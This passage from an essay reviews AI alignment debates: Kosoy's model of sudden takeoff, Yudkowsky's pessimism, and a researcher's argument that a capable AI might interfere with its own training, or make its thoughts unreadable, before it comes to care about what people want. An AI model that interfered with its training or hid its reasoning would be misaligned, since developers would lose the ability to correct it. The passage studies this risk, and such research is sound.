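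In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI, questions whether AI progress would stay steady. Christiano had modelled such progress with the equation dx/dt = x². One solution is x = 1/(10 − t), which rises smoothly but becomes infinite at year 10. Kosoy suggests that AI designed specifically to improve itself could follow a second curve of this kind, which starts lower and later overtakes the first.

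For example, let the second curve be 0.2/(6 − t). Progress is gradual until the two curves meet at year 5, when both equal 0.2. It then becomes five times as fast, and the level becomes infinite at year 6 instead of year 10. So a gradual past does not rule out a sudden acceleration. The model does not show that a second curve exists, although Kosoy thinks her own theoretical work makes one plausible.

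She also argues that uncertainty is a reason for more worry. If engineers overlook something important in a rocket's design, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to be more fuel-efficient. This is a strong argument for caution if a good outcome requires getting many things right, but it gives no reason to think that a particular method will fail.

In a comment on the review, Yudkowsky wrote that neither experiments on weak, safe systems nor theory on paper would solve the problem, and that people should stop and increase human intelligence first. When someone asked how these more intelligent people would solve it, he said they could do it however they liked. His claim rules out almost everything researchers could do today, but the only property those methods share is that present-day people would be using them. Without a more specific property, researchers cannot tell from his claim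 which step they would have to change.

Another comment, under Soares's post, described a possible exception to such pessimism. The commenter had designed an agent and proved that, with one setting high enough, it would not try to kill everyone and would eventually at least match human intelligence. The proof assumes that the agent's initial hypotheses include a correct description of the world, and the design requires far too much computation to run. If the proof is correct, a theorem ruling out safe AI would have to rely on the limits on computing power, or on the fact that no real agent starts with a correct description of the world.

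### The search for one hard core

In 2026 one researcher tried to find a single obstacle behind the many failed proposals, reasoning that so many failures suggest a common cause. Failures alone are weak evidence of this, but the proposed obstacle is more specific than the sharp left turn:

1. Nobody can write down a formula for "do what this person wants". Even "obey whoever uses this terminal" goes wrong if the AI takes over the terminal.
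2. The AI must therefore learn what the person wants and also learn to care about it. People want different things in different circumstances, so it probably has to act and observe the results.
3. An AI competent enough to learn in this way may also be competent enough to interfere with its own training.
4. Developers normally correct a system by using it, finding its mistakes and training it again. They lose this option if the AI starts to interfere before it has learned to care about the right things.

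The theory of learning by trial and error gives this some support. Suppose a closed door hides a treasure in one possible world and an inescapable trap in another. A learner that never opens the door misses the treasure in the first world, and a learner that opens it is caught in the second. Without other information, no learner can do as well as possible in both. People avoid many real traps because they inherit such information in the form of warnings like pain and disgust.

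The second step is the weakest, because language models learn a great deal from text about what people want before developers train them to act. A commenter made a related point about the first step, that developers can give a model its goal in words instead of a formula if it understands human language. The researcher replied that later training with rewards might change what those words mean to the model. A model could also know what people want without caring about it. But developers can try to make it care while it is still too weak to interfere, so the order of events in steps 3 and 4 is an empirical question.

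The researcher considers a few ways to avoid the problem. A system that only makes predictions has less reason to interfere with its training but is also less useful. Developers could try to read an AI's thoughts and correct it early, but a competent AI with the wrong goals would benefit from making its thoughts unreadable. These objections describe plausible dangers but do not show that they are unavoidable.

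A formal version of the argument would be an equation for the trade-off between competence and safety. The researcher leaves this equation for future work and suspects that finding it may be nearly as hard as solving alignment. The recent theorems by Nayebi and Yao do not provide it, because neither models an AI whose abilities generalize further than its goals.

Researchers could first study the same question on a small scale. Armstrong and Gorman's images already separate two goals that fit the same training labels. Researchers could train increasingly capable systems on tasks like this, then test each one where the goals conflict. If the more capable systems kept their skills in the new situations but pursued the wrong goal more often, that would support Soares's claim about how abilities and alignment generalize. The experiment could not show what happens in systems far more capable than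 the ones tested.
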